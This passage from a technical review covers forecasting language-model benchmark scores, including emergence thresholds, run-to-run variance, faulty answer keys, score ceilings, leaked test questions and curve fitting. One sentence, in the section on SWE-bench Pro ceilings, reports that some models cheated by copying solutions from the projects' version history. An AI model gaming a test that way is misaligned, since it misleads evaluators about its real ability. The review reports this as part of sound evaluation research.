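The group then re-scored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the correct option and by the Brier score. The probability stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only up to the level of guessing. On a four-option test with evenly distributed answers, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% has a Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75. Neither model has learned anything about the questions, so an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 is not evidence of ability.

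Du and colleagues apply this reasoning to the LaMDA result. They infer from the published values that the Brier scores were averaged over the answer options, which would put the guessing level at 0.25 for two options and 0.16 for five. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing, and the smaller models' smooth improvement was not progress on the task. That would be a serious objection, but it does not affect the GPT-3 arithmetic result, where the small models scored above chance.

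The thresholds have other possible explanations. Du's group tried continuous metrics on the two exam benchmarks but scored GSM8K only by exact match, so the scoring rule could still explain the jump in mathematics. On the exam benchmarks, the thresholds may have appeared because the models were learning to answer in the required format. But RACE, a reading test with a similar format, showed no threshold, a difference Du and colleagues attribute to difficulty. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that pooling easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold where separate curves would be smoother, so researchers should also plot groups of questions separately.

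If the threshold is real, forecasters can use a scaling law to work out how large a model must be to reach it. But they need to know the threshold first, and the figure of 2.2 applies only to this group's tokenizer and training text. The flat part of a benchmark's curve doesn't show where a different developer's models will start to improve.

### Training runs that succeed or fail by chance

Du's group trained each of its three large models once, as nearly all scaling studies do. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. One task was to add numbers longer than any in training. At many network sizes, the runs fell into two groups. Some learned a method that worked on longer numbers, and the others failed almost completely.

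A forecaster who trains one model at each size may therefore see a sudden jump even though the odds of success change only gradually. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs score zero, and that the share of successful runs rises from 20% to 40% to 60% as models grow. The average score rises steadily, from 18% to 36% to 54%, but the most common result goes straight from zero to 90%. Zhao and colleagues observed this pattern in their addition experiments. When they replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, the runs still fell into two groups.

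Pretraining a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the group instead took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and randomized their last attention layer and output layer. It then trained them further on mixtures of news articles and MMLU questions, with 80 seeds per mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's runs split into one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or above, while the larger model's runs all scored around chance or better. The loss on MMLU answers also split into clusters, but the general training loss did not, so runs with about the same general loss can have very different scores.

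The split in this result is mostly between runs that learned the answer format and runs that did not. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so the runs near zero had failed to produce valid answers. Randomizing two layers is also only a rough imitation of pretraining from scratch.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided the second problem in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* by studying Pythia, a family of open models with many released checkpoints. They used five of its smaller sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten complete pretraining runs from different seeds at each size. One test was whether a model could continue a sequence that had already appeared in the prompt. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten runs did at each of the two largest of these sizes. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

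The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The network's attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on, acquired new patterns at the same point. When the researchers copied the patterns of 16 heads into the checkpoint just before the jump, most of the improvement appeared there too. The choice of metric cannot explain this, because probability is continuous and the researchers had changed the network itself.

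However, Baherwani and colleagues tested mostly single prompts, and a benchmark combines hundreds or thousands of questions. If different questions need different skills and a model acquires these at different times, its overall score can rise smoothly even though the model acquires each skill suddenly. Random variation between runs should therefore matter most for narrow tests, where it limits the accuracy of forecasts whichever loss they use. For example, if half the runs at some scale score 90% and half score zero, the forecast with the smallest root-mean-square error is 45%, which is wrong by 45 points for every run.

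### Fine-tuning as an early signal

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict where a score would begin to rise using only models that still scored about as well as guessing. They found that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task moves the start of the rise to a higher loss, so that weaker models begin to show the ability. The more examples they used, the further it moved. They described the curve with two straight pieces:

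score = floor + slope × max(T − L, 0)

L is the pretraining loss and T is the threshold below which the score starts to rise. They fitted T as a function of the number of fine-tuning examples, n:

T(n) = k × (log n)^γ + m

Here k, γ and m are constants. Reducing n to the few examples researchers normally put in a prompt gives a prediction for models without fine-tuning.

The group fitted the formula on checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an open model family, and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. The predictions for four benchmarks were all within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. The group then withheld the later checkpoints to see how early the prediction would still work. The table compares the compute of the first model above the threshold with that of the strongest model needed for a successful prediction.

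| Benchmark | Task | How far ahead, in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

The tolerance of 0.1 nats is generous. Under the scaling law that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, it is about the difference in loss between a 3-billion- and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text. Many predictions were much closer than this, but one that barely fell within the tolerance would be little help to a developer trying to work out which model in a series would first show an ability.

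The method also predicts only where scores start to rise and does not reliably predict how high they will go. Snell and colleagues point out that forecasting across a fourfold increase in compute is far less than the thousandfold increase OpenAI reported for GPT-4, on a task where the smaller models were already making progress. They made one forecast for a harder test, the APPS programming problems. All of Meta's Llama 2 models scored close to zero on it, and they estimated that a model trained on the same data would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger Llama 2 model to check this against.

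Fine-tuning also requires access to a model's parameters and enough examples of the task. Snell and colleagues expect it may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills. This possible weakness with agents matters more now than in 2024, because developers increasingly sell models to carry out long tasks on their own.

### What remains in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. In 2023, Schaeffer's group defined emergence as change that is both sharp and unpredictable. Du's group calls an ability emergent if models above some loss lack it and models below that loss have it. An ability can be emergent in Du's sense and still be predictable if fine-tuning can reveal the threshold early.

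The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps and leave others. That fits the evidence well, but it does not help a forecaster whose scores on a new benchmark are near chance, because nobody has shown how to tell in advance whether a continuous metric will smooth out the jump on a given task. Even when researchers find no gradual progress below a threshold, a better measurement might reveal some. The fine-tuning results suggest that this happens at least sometimes, although Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning exposes an ability the model already has or speeds up its formation.

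It is also unclear how much chance affects the largest models. Larger models generally succeeded more reliably in these experiments, although Zhao and colleagues found that success on a counting task became less likely over some ranges of model size. The general trend suggests that today's frontier models would vary little from run to run on skills that small models sometimes learn. That inference does not extend to the hardest skills, which frontier models are only beginning to learn, and developers are unlikely to repeat a frontier training run 80 times to measure the variation.

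### Which score to forecast

The log probability of the correct answer is the easiest of these scores to extrapolate. It suits a developer comparing its own models but means little to anybody else. On multiple-choice questions, it can improve while the model continues to pick wrong options, so a forecaster who uses it there also needs to predict the probabilities of the wrong options.

The Brier score takes the wrong options into account. It suits users who act on the model's probabilities, such as a doctor who orders further tests when a diagnosis is uncertain. It has little advantage over the correct option's share for predicting accuracy, and it is easy to misread unless the forecaster also reports the score that random guessing would get.

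For programs and mathematical answers that a computer can check, the pass rate, or the share of a model's attempts at a task that pass the check, is often a better score to predict. In their 2024 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues cite Hu and others' finding that sampling enough attempts can reveal arbitrarily small pass rates, though this takes a lot of compute. For example, estimating a pass rate of one in 10,000 to within about 10% takes around a million attempts. The pass rate also has a direct practical meaning for anyone who can keep trying, such as an attacker or a programmer with automatic tests. A model that passes a particular task 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts.

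Accuracy is the hardest score to extrapolate, but it is often what the user needs to know. Snell and colleagues argue against the metric explanation on these grounds, noting that many decisions depend on a discontinuous measure. For example, a firm may want a model to fill in invoices. If a clerk will correct the output, the number of wrong entries matters, and that falls gradually. But if the firm plans to send the invoices unchecked, each one must be entirely right, so the jump in exact match is a real change in the model's value to the firm.

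The forecaster can extrapolate one score and report another. The firm that sends invoices unchecked would predict the loss on the correct entries, then convert the whole range of uncertainty to exact match. If each invoice has 20 tokens of equal difficulty and the predicted loss is 0.051 nats per token, give or take 0.01, the firm should expect between 29% and 44% of its invoices to be entirely correct.

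## Allowing for wrong answer keys, score ceilings and leaked test questions

Even a forecaster who knew a model's loss exactly and had the right curve from loss to score would miss the model's benchmark score by some amount. Every test has a limited number of questions, many tests contain faulty ones, and the model may have seen some of the questions during training. Having too few questions only scatters scores around the curve, but faulty and leaked questions push scores in a particular direction, so they can distort the curve and the forecast for every later model.

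### Sampling error

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all those its makers could have written. If a model would get a share p of all such questions right, its score on n of them has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasts made from small models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The table applies the formula to five of them, using the scores of a model with 7 billion parameters. Social IQa's questions are about everyday social situations, and OpenBookQA's are about elementary science.

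| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 49.0% | 0.4 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 81.3% | 0.4 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 59.9% | 1.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 61.9% | 1.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 49.4% | 2.2 |

A two-point forecast miss is well outside the sampling error on MMLU but within it on OpenBookQA. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. A test on which models score about 50% needs 10,000 questions for a one-point miss to equal two standard errors.

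Averaging over benchmarks reduces sampling error less than one would expect from the total number of questions. The eight benchmarks have over 33,000 questions in total, but the plain average of their scores has a standard error of about 0.4 points, no better than MMLU alone, because OpenBookQA's 500 questions count for as much as MMLU's 14,042.

The formula can overstate the noise, because forecasters usually fit the curve and check the forecast on the same questions. If those questions happen to be easy, small and large models both score higher, and the fitted curve already includes much of that effect. The remaining noise comes from training, since another run might have produced a model that got different questions right. Suppose a model always gets a third of the questions right and a third wrong, and has an independent 50% chance on each of the rest in any given run. On 500 questions,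 the standard error is then 1.3 points instead of 2.2. However, training noise can also change many answers together, as the variation between neighbouring checkpoints suggests, and that would raise the standard error.

### What audits have found

A larger test doesn't help if the answer key is wrong. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang et al., 2024), 14 experts checked 5,700 questions, 100 from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and found faults in more than 9% of them. Adjusting for the subjects' different sizes gives an estimate of 6.49% for the whole test. Some questions had the wrong answer in the key. Others had no correct option, had several, or referred to something the reader could not see, such as "equation 16" of an unnamed textbook. Of the virology questions checked, 57% were faulty.

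Gema and colleagues also found that removing the faulty questions changed the models' rankings. On virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first. Some of the changes are hard to believe, though. GPT-4's score on human sexuality drops from 91% to 43% when only the sound questions are counted, which could happen only if more than 80% of that subject's questions were faulty. A failed test run is more likely.

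Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, studied older benchmarks that researchers had largely abandoned once top models scored 90 to 95%. Many people assumed that the remaining errors came from faults in the tests. The group gave questions from fifteen benchmarks to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that any model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions, such as one that began with ten cattle stalls and ended with twenty. They call the cleaned versions platinum benchmarks, because a score of 100% should be attainable.

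About 5% of GSM8K questions were faulty, as were up to 30% of questions in some reading tests. On most of the benchmarks, faults in the test caused more than half of the models' apparent mistakes. The rest were real mistakes, and on most of the cleaned benchmarks no model got every question right. A forecaster who sees scores level off at 95% therefore can't assume that 95% is the ceiling.

Programming tests are harder to mark. In the SWE-bench benchmarks, which are built from real changes to software projects, a model reads a description of a problem and changes the code. It passes if the new code passes hidden tests, most of which the project's programmers wrote for their own solution. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 of that benchmark's 500 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts.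 They judged 82 of the 138 (59.4%) to be flawed, which is 16.4% of the whole benchmark. In one task, the hidden tests call a function by a name that isn't in the problem description, so many correct solutions fail.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. Experienced engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken.

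FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had a similar rate of faults. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that a month later, Epoch had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 42%.

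The way auditors choose questions affects which faults they find. Gema's group drew questions at random. Vendrow's group and OpenAI's first audit looked only at questions that models got wrong, so they mainly found faults that lower scores and could easily miss a test that accepts bad answers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, took the opposite approach in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It asked four maintainers of projects used in SWE-bench Verified to review code that had passed the automatic tests. They would have rejected much of it, but not every rejection counts as a wrong answer, because maintainers can reject working code for its style.

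Auditors can also reach different verdicts on the same benchmark. An earlier Epoch AI review described the error rate in SWE-bench Verified as relatively low, but Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark now labels it "Flawed".

### From an error rate to a score ceiling

If a share e of the questions is faulty, the highest score a faultless model can expect is

ceiling = 1 − e × (1 − c)

where c is the model's chance of getting the point on a faulty question anyway. When the key marks a wrong option as correct, c is zero, because a faultless model picks the right one. When two options are right and the key lists only one, c is about a half. When no option is right, the model can only guess.

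Forecasters often set c to zero and subtract the error rate from 100%. The table compares the resulting ceilings with high scores models have reached.

| Benchmark | Faulty share | Ceiling if c = 0 | Score reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5% | 95% | about 95% |
| MMLU, virology | 57% | 43% | 60% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 16.4% | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro, agents' count | 27.4% | 72.6% | 80.3% |
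| SWE-bench Pro, engineers' count | 34.1% | 65.9% | 80.3% |

Models have scored well above the supposed ceiling on virology and SWE-bench Pro. Guessing explains most of the excess on virology. Llama 3.1 405B got 93% of the sound virology questions right and 57% overall. If 57% of the questions in the whole subject are faulty, it must have matched the key on about 30% of the faulty ones, a little above the 25% expected from guessing. If models match the key on the same 30% of faulty questions across all of MMLU, its ceiling is about 95.5%, compared with 93.5% if they never match it.

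Guessing can't explain scores on SWE-bench Pro, because the model has to write working code. A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks. Even if it passed every sound task, at least 56 of the tasks it passed were broken by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers' count. Some broken tasks can therefore still be passed.

One reason is that OpenAI also counted a task as broken if its tests were too weak to reject incomplete solutions. Such tests raise scores. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. If these tasks are treated as passable, the ceiling rises to about 75% by the engineers' count and 77% by the agents' count. Both are below 80.3%.

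Some models must therefore have passed tasks that reviewers considered unfair. They may have guessed an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, or the reviewers may have been too strict. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had also cheated by copying solutions from the projects' version history. A separate audit, in the forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, counted only unsolvable tasks and put them at 15 to 24% of the benchmark. That implies a ceiling between 76% and 85%, and models have already reached a score in that range.

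To estimate a ceiling, a forecaster should therefore count only the questions on which a right answer would be marked wrong. Accepting wrong answers doesn't lower the ceiling, but it makes scores a less accurate measure of ability.

### How a wrong ceiling bends the curve

A wrong ceiling can barely affect how well a curve fits the observed scores but cause large errors when the curve is extrapolated. Suppose faulty questions cap a test at 90%, guessing earns no points, and scores follow an S-shaped logistic curve as loss falls. Three small models, with losses that fall in equal steps, score 10.7%, 24.2% and 45.0%. A forecaster who doesn't know about the faulty questions fits a logistic curve that levels off at 100%. This curve passes within 0.3 points of all three scores, so the fit looks fine. The table extends both curves.

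| Steps in loss beyond the best small model | Actual score | Forecast with a 100% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8% | 68.2% |
| 2 | 79.3% | 84.9% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 93.6% |
| 4 | 88.4% | 97.4% |

The forecast is two points too high at the first step and nine points too high at the fourth. Because the predicted loss was exactly right, the forecaster would count all of this as translation error, even though the relation between loss and ability never changed.

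Bhagia and colleagues added an artificial data point with zero loss and 100% accuracy to keep their fitted curve stable on noisy tasks. This built a 100% ceiling into their fits. It probably made little difference on MMLU, where their target models scored around 50%, but it would matter more for a model close to the ceiling.

The forecaster can instead let the data determine the ceiling. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tried this in an appendix. They predict accuracy directly from training compute, and the version with a ceiling is

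−log Q = A/C^α + E

Q is accuracy, C is compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. As compute grows, the first term approaches zero and accuracy approaches exp(−E). Setting E to zero gives a ceiling of 100%. The group fitted the formula to models trained with less than 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on models with up to about six times that compute.

The fitted ceiling stayed at 100% on seven of the twelve benchmarks. It was 90.3% for PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), 91.2% for HellaSwag and 94.7% for LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), and the group considers these values meaningful. The group thinks the ceilings for Winogrande (77.6%) and WebQS (51.0%) are unlikely to be correct. All the models used in those two fits scored far below 100%, so the data contained little information about where the curve would level off.

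| Benchmark | Fitted ceiling | Average error without a ceiling (points) | Average error with a fitted ceiling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 90.3% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| HellaSwag | 91.2% | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| LAMBADA | 94.7% | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| WebQS | 51.0% | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| GSM8K | 100% | 5.6 | 6.4 |

The two error columns aren't fully comparable because Krajewski and colleagues used different fitting methods for them. On GSM8K, the error changed by 0.8 points even though the ceiling was 100% both times, so the method alone can make a difference of that size. The improvements on PIQA and HellaSwag are clearly larger than that, but LAMBADA's improvement of 0.9 points is only slightly larger.

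The WebQS forecast also improved, even though its fitted ceiling is almost certainly wrong. An extra constant can improve a curve's short-range forecast without matching the test's true limit, so the improvement doesn't confirm the ceiling. The group also doesn't specify whether the fitted ceilings are raw scores or scores corrected for guessing. If PIQA's ceiling of 90.3% is a corrected score, the raw ceiling would be about 95%, since guessing gives about 53%.

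Krajewski and colleagues advise checking a fitted ceiling against the number of faulty questions. A forecaster can use the independent estimate from an audit to fix the ceiling or at least limit its range.

### Leaked questions

Developers train models on text from the internet, which contains many benchmarks and their answers. Training on this material is called contamination, and it can raise a model's score without making the model more capable.

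OpenAI found signs of leaked test questions when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the auditors had considered almost impossible. One task needed a setting with a particular name, though the problem description did not require that name. In its reasoning, the model recalled the name and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. All three reproduced the original solution or exact problem details for certain tasks. This is strong evidence that they were trained on some of the benchmark, though it does not measure how many points they gained as a result.

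Gema and colleagues propose using the faulty questions to test for memorization. A model that reasons correctly should disagree with a wrong key, so a high score on faulty questions may be a sign that it memorized the answers. They found that models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones in professional law and formal logic. The law result is weaker evidence than it seems, because some law questions are faulty in that they assume American law without stating it. A model that makes the same assumption can find the expected answer without having seen it before.

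Contamination is a particular problem for forecasts from general loss. A test of 1,000 questions with 100 tokens each makes up only one ten-millionth of a training run of one trillion tokens, far too little to affect the loss on general text. Contamination therefore raises the model's score without changing its general loss. It does lower task loss, because the model gives the memorized answers a higher probability, so a scaling law fitted to clean models will predict too high a task loss.

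The most direct check for leaked test questions is to write new questions. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM8K by writing GSM1k, a set designed to match the original in style and difficulty. Some model families scored noticeably lower on the new questions, while the leading models showed little sign of a drop.

A model that saw many of the test questions may still score only slightly lower on new ones. If it has memorized a share m of the test and would otherwise get a share s of the questions right, its score is m + (1 − m)s, which is m(1 − s) higher than it would be without memorization. Memorizing 10% of a test adds four points for a model that would have scored 60%, but only half a point for one that would have scored 95%. Sampling error makes even the larger gain hard to detect. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new questions and scores around 60%, the difference has a standard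 error of about 2.2 points.

### Practice at the test's format

A model can also benefit from practising the type of question on a test, even if it has never seen the actual questions. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt called this "training on the test task" in a 2024 study. They found that newer models outperformed older ones with similar training compute on tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, but most of this advantage disappeared when they fine-tuned all the models on the same task data before testing.

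Practice can greatly raise a model's score on multiple-choice tests. Bhagia and colleagues note that models don't learn to answer with an option's letter until they have several billion parameters, although much smaller ones make steady progress when researchers compare the probabilities of the full answers. Adding exam questions to the training data may help a small model learn to use the letters. The model's MMLU score could then rise well above chance while its loss on ordinary text barely changes.

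Testing on new questions does not reveal this kind of advantage, because the practice helps just as much on them. Whether the advantage counts as an error depends on the purpose of the forecast. A developer that wants to predict its next model's MMLU score should include the effect of practice and give the small models the same amount of practice. Someone who uses MMLU to judge general knowledge should try to remove that effect.

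### Which faults a forecaster can correct

These faults show up differently in the data, so a forecaster who can see individual answers and retest the models has a fair chance of telling them apart.

| Fault | How it shows in the data | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Too few questions | Scores scatter on both sides of the curve, most of all on small tests | Add questions, or report the standard error |
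| Questions that reject right answers | Strong models from different developers fail the same questions and level off together | Repair or remove the questions |
| Questions that accept wrong answers | Answers that pass the automatic check fail when a person reviews them | Write stricter checks |
| Leaked questions | Some models lie above the curve on old questions but not on new ones | Use the scores on new questions |
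| Practice at the format | Some models lie above the curve on old and new questions alike | Give every model the same practice before testing |

Faulty questions are the easiest of these problems to correct once someone has audited the test, but removing them leaves fewer questions. Gema's group checked a sample of MMLU questions and found a little under 5,200 of them sound. A score near 50% on those questions has a standard error of about 0.7 points, compared with 0.4 on the full MMLU. For a strong model, this extra noise is small compared with the bias of several points that the faulty questions cause. Contamination is harder to correct because developers seldom reveal which questions were in their training data, and new questions can also leak once they are public.

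Forecasters also have to fit a new curve when a benchmark is corrected. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models rank in a similar order on the second version of FrontierMath but score higher across the board. If a forecaster plotted old models' scores on the first version alongside new models' scores on the second, part of the apparent progress would come from the corrections. To avoid this, the forecaster has to rerun the old models on the corrected problems, which isn't possible for models that their developers have withdrawn.

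## Fitting the curve from loss to accuracy

After choosing a loss and a score and estimating the score ceiling, a forecaster fits the curve from loss to accuracy on small models. Several quite different curves can fit those models equally well, so the choice between them matters most outside the fitted range of losses, where there are no data to guide it.

### Choosing the models

All the models used to fit the curve should come from one training mixture, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that training data largely determines how one loss relates to another. A forecaster who pools models from several mixtures may fit a single curve to points that lie on several different curves.

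The models also need to cover a wide range of losses. In 2025, Lourie and colleagues compared two projects' results on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Scores in one project seemed unrelated to loss, but only because its models covered too narrow a range. A trend was visible in the other project, whose models covered a wider range.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, fitted their curve from loss to benchmark error on only six models, with 11 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The largest model accounted for almost 90% of the compute used to train the six. The group had left it out when fitting a scaling law for loss, but found that the fit for benchmark error benefited from models trained with more compute. This suggests that very small models are less informative about how loss translates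 into benchmark error than about loss.

Bhagia and colleagues got many more points by including about 1,400 checkpoints from their 16 small models. Using checkpoints requires no extra training, but those from one run share a random seed and an order of training data, so they provide much less independent information than 1,400 separate models would. To reduce the noise, the group averaged over five consecutive checkpoints and dropped the first 10% of each run, when a model is changing fastest. Averaging five independent measurements would cut the noise by more than half, but neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so the actual reduction is probably smaller.

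Before fitting the curve, the forecaster should set aside the largest models to test it. Gadre's group held out a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took about 20 times the compute of all six fitted models combined.

### Functional forms

Gadre and colleagues plotted average error on 17 benchmarks against loss on C4 web text and saw what looked like an exponential curve. They fitted

Err = ε − k × exp(−γL)

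Err is the share of questions the model gets wrong, L is the general loss, and ε, k and γ are constants. A very weak model has an error close to ε, and the second term is the improvement over ε. If γ = 2, for example, each 0.1-nat fall in loss would make that improvement 22% larger. Since exp(L) is the perplexity, another common measure of how badly a model predicts text, the formula can also be written as a power law in perplexity.

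The group proposed this formula for averages and warned that single tasks can be hard to predict. It kept the 17 of 46 benchmarks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance, so the formula describes tasks that small models had already begun to learn. The formula sets no separate limit on accuracy, and predicted error stops falling only because the loss cannot go below its irreducible value.

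Bhagia's group used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with four constants:

Acc = b + a/(1 + exp(k(L − L₀)))

L is now the task loss. The constant b is the score at very high loss, which should be close to chance, and b + a is the ceiling. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and k sets how steep the curve is there. The curve has to flatten at both ends because a model with a high loss on the correct answers can do no better than chance, while a model with a very low loss must get nearly everything right.

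Meta's researchers used the same kind of curve in 2024 to forecast Llama 3's benchmark scores. They fitted it to their own small models and the older Llama 2 models, which added points at lower losses. But the Llama 2 models had been trained on somewhat different data with a different tokenizer.

The exponential and the sigmoid are closely related. When L is well above L₀, the 1 in the sigmoid's denominator hardly matters, and the formula reduces to

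Acc ≈ b + a × exp(kL₀) × exp(−kL)

This is Gadre's exponential, written for accuracy instead of error. The two forms differ only once models are good enough for the sigmoid to start levelling off towards its maximum.

Yangyi Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, fitted a straight line, which is simpler still, to models that had passed the point where the score begins to rise. Dropping the models that score at chance makes sense, because their scores can't be used to estimate how steep the rise will be. A line also has only two constants, so noise affects it less than it affects a sigmoid. But a line has no ceiling, and the method can't be used until some models have started to improve. Snell and colleagues point out that most earlier work on predicting benchmark scores shares the second limitation.

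The forecaster should decide which models to drop based on their loss rather than their score. On a four-option test with 500 questions, a model that only guesses has about a 15% chance of scoring above 27%. If the forecaster keeps every model above 27%, some of the weakest models will be included by luck, and their inflated scores will make the fitted line too flat.

*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) divides each benchmark into groups of questions of similar difficulty before fitting, because an average of several S-curves may not be an S-curve. Suppose half the questions on a test become solvable at a loss of about 1.0 and the other half at about 0.4, both fairly abruptly (k = 15), and that random guessing scores zero. The average score is 48% at a loss of 0.8, 50% at 0.7 and 52% at 0.6. A forecaster who fits a single sigmoid to models in this range would probably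 conclude that the test has a ceiling near 50%, but the score reaches 98% at a loss of 0.2. Fitting each group separately would avoid this mistake, provided that some models had started to solve the harder questions.

The method, called Clustering-On-Difficulty, groups questions with a clustering algorithm and filters out some of the groups, so the forecaster needs another step to predict the score on the whole test from the remaining questions. Smaller groups also have noisier scores. And if the forecaster uses the same models' answers both to sort the questions and to fit the curves, some questions will land in the hard group only because those models happened to get them wrong.

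All these formulas assume that accuracy never falls as loss decreases. Lourie and colleagues found exceptions among the 46 tasks that Gadre's group had tested. On some tasks, scores fell as loss decreased, and on others they rose and then fell, or fell and then rose. No choice of constants can make a sigmoid or an exponential fit scores that change direction.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple family of formulas describes how accuracy changes on every task, and replaces the formula with a neural network trained on the records of openly released models. The network predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. This is good evidence that the usual formulas discard useful information, but weaker evidence about forecasts far beyond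 existing models, because the network's training data has no examples from that range.

### Why a good fit can extrapolate badly

This example uses a four-option test, so b = 0.25, and two sigmoids. Curve A has a = 0.75, k = 5 and L₀ = 0.65, which gives a ceiling of 100%. Curve B has a = 0.45, k = 5.4 and L₀ = 0.793, which gives a ceiling of 70%. The small models have losses of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, and their scores lie exactly on curve A. The table also includes an exponential that passes through the same three scores and a straight line fitted to them by least squares.

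| Task loss | Curve A | Curve B | Exponential | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 29.5% | 29.5% | 29.5% | 29.3% |
| 1.1 | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.6% |
| 1.0 | 36.1% | 36.1% | 36.1% | 35.9% |
| 0.9 | 41.7% | 41.2% | 42.0% | 39.2% |
| 0.8 | 49.1% | 47.1% | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| 0.7 | 57.8% | 53.0% | 64.0% | 45.8% |
| 0.5 | 75.9% | 62.3% | 113.2% | 52.4% |

Curves A and B differ by no more than 0.1 points at all three of the small models' losses. On a test as large as MMLU, sampling error alone is about 0.4 points, so no realistic amount of testing at those losses could distinguish them. But the curves differ by about 5 points at a loss of 0.7 and 14 points at 0.5. The exponential also fits the data perfectly, but it predicts an impossible score at 0.5. Even the straight line is within half a point of the data.

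This happens because a and L₀ appear in the simplified formula for high losses only as the product a × exp(kL₀). A forecaster can therefore lower the ceiling, move the midpoint to a higher loss to compensate, and get nearly the same curve over the small models. The three models here are a little too close to the midpoint for the formula to be exact, but a slight change in k makes up most of the difference.

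Scores from below the midpoint therefore do not determine the ceiling. Adding more models with losses between 1.0 and 1.2 would not help, however precisely the forecaster measured them, but a single model at 0.8 would help a great deal, because the two curves differ there by 2 points, almost five times the sampling error on MMLU. This is a practical reason to spend most of the budget on the largest model in the series, as Gadre's group did.

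Curve A is close to the curve that Bhagia and colleagues fitted for MMLU, which had a = 0.74, k = 4.83 and L₀ = 0.62. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 49%, which corresponds to a task loss of about 0.78 on their curve. Curves A and B are still less than 3 points apart at that loss, so an accurate forecast for that model would be only weak evidence that the ceiling is right.

### The artificial anchor point

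Bhagia's group added an artificial data point at zero loss and 100% accuracy, so all eight of its fitted curves had ceilings between 99% and 100%.

With task loss, the point at zero loss and perfect accuracy is true by definition. Zero loss means that the model gives a probability of 1 to every answer in the key, so it matches the key on every question, even where the key is wrong. The point would make no sense with general loss, because no model can get below the irreducible loss.

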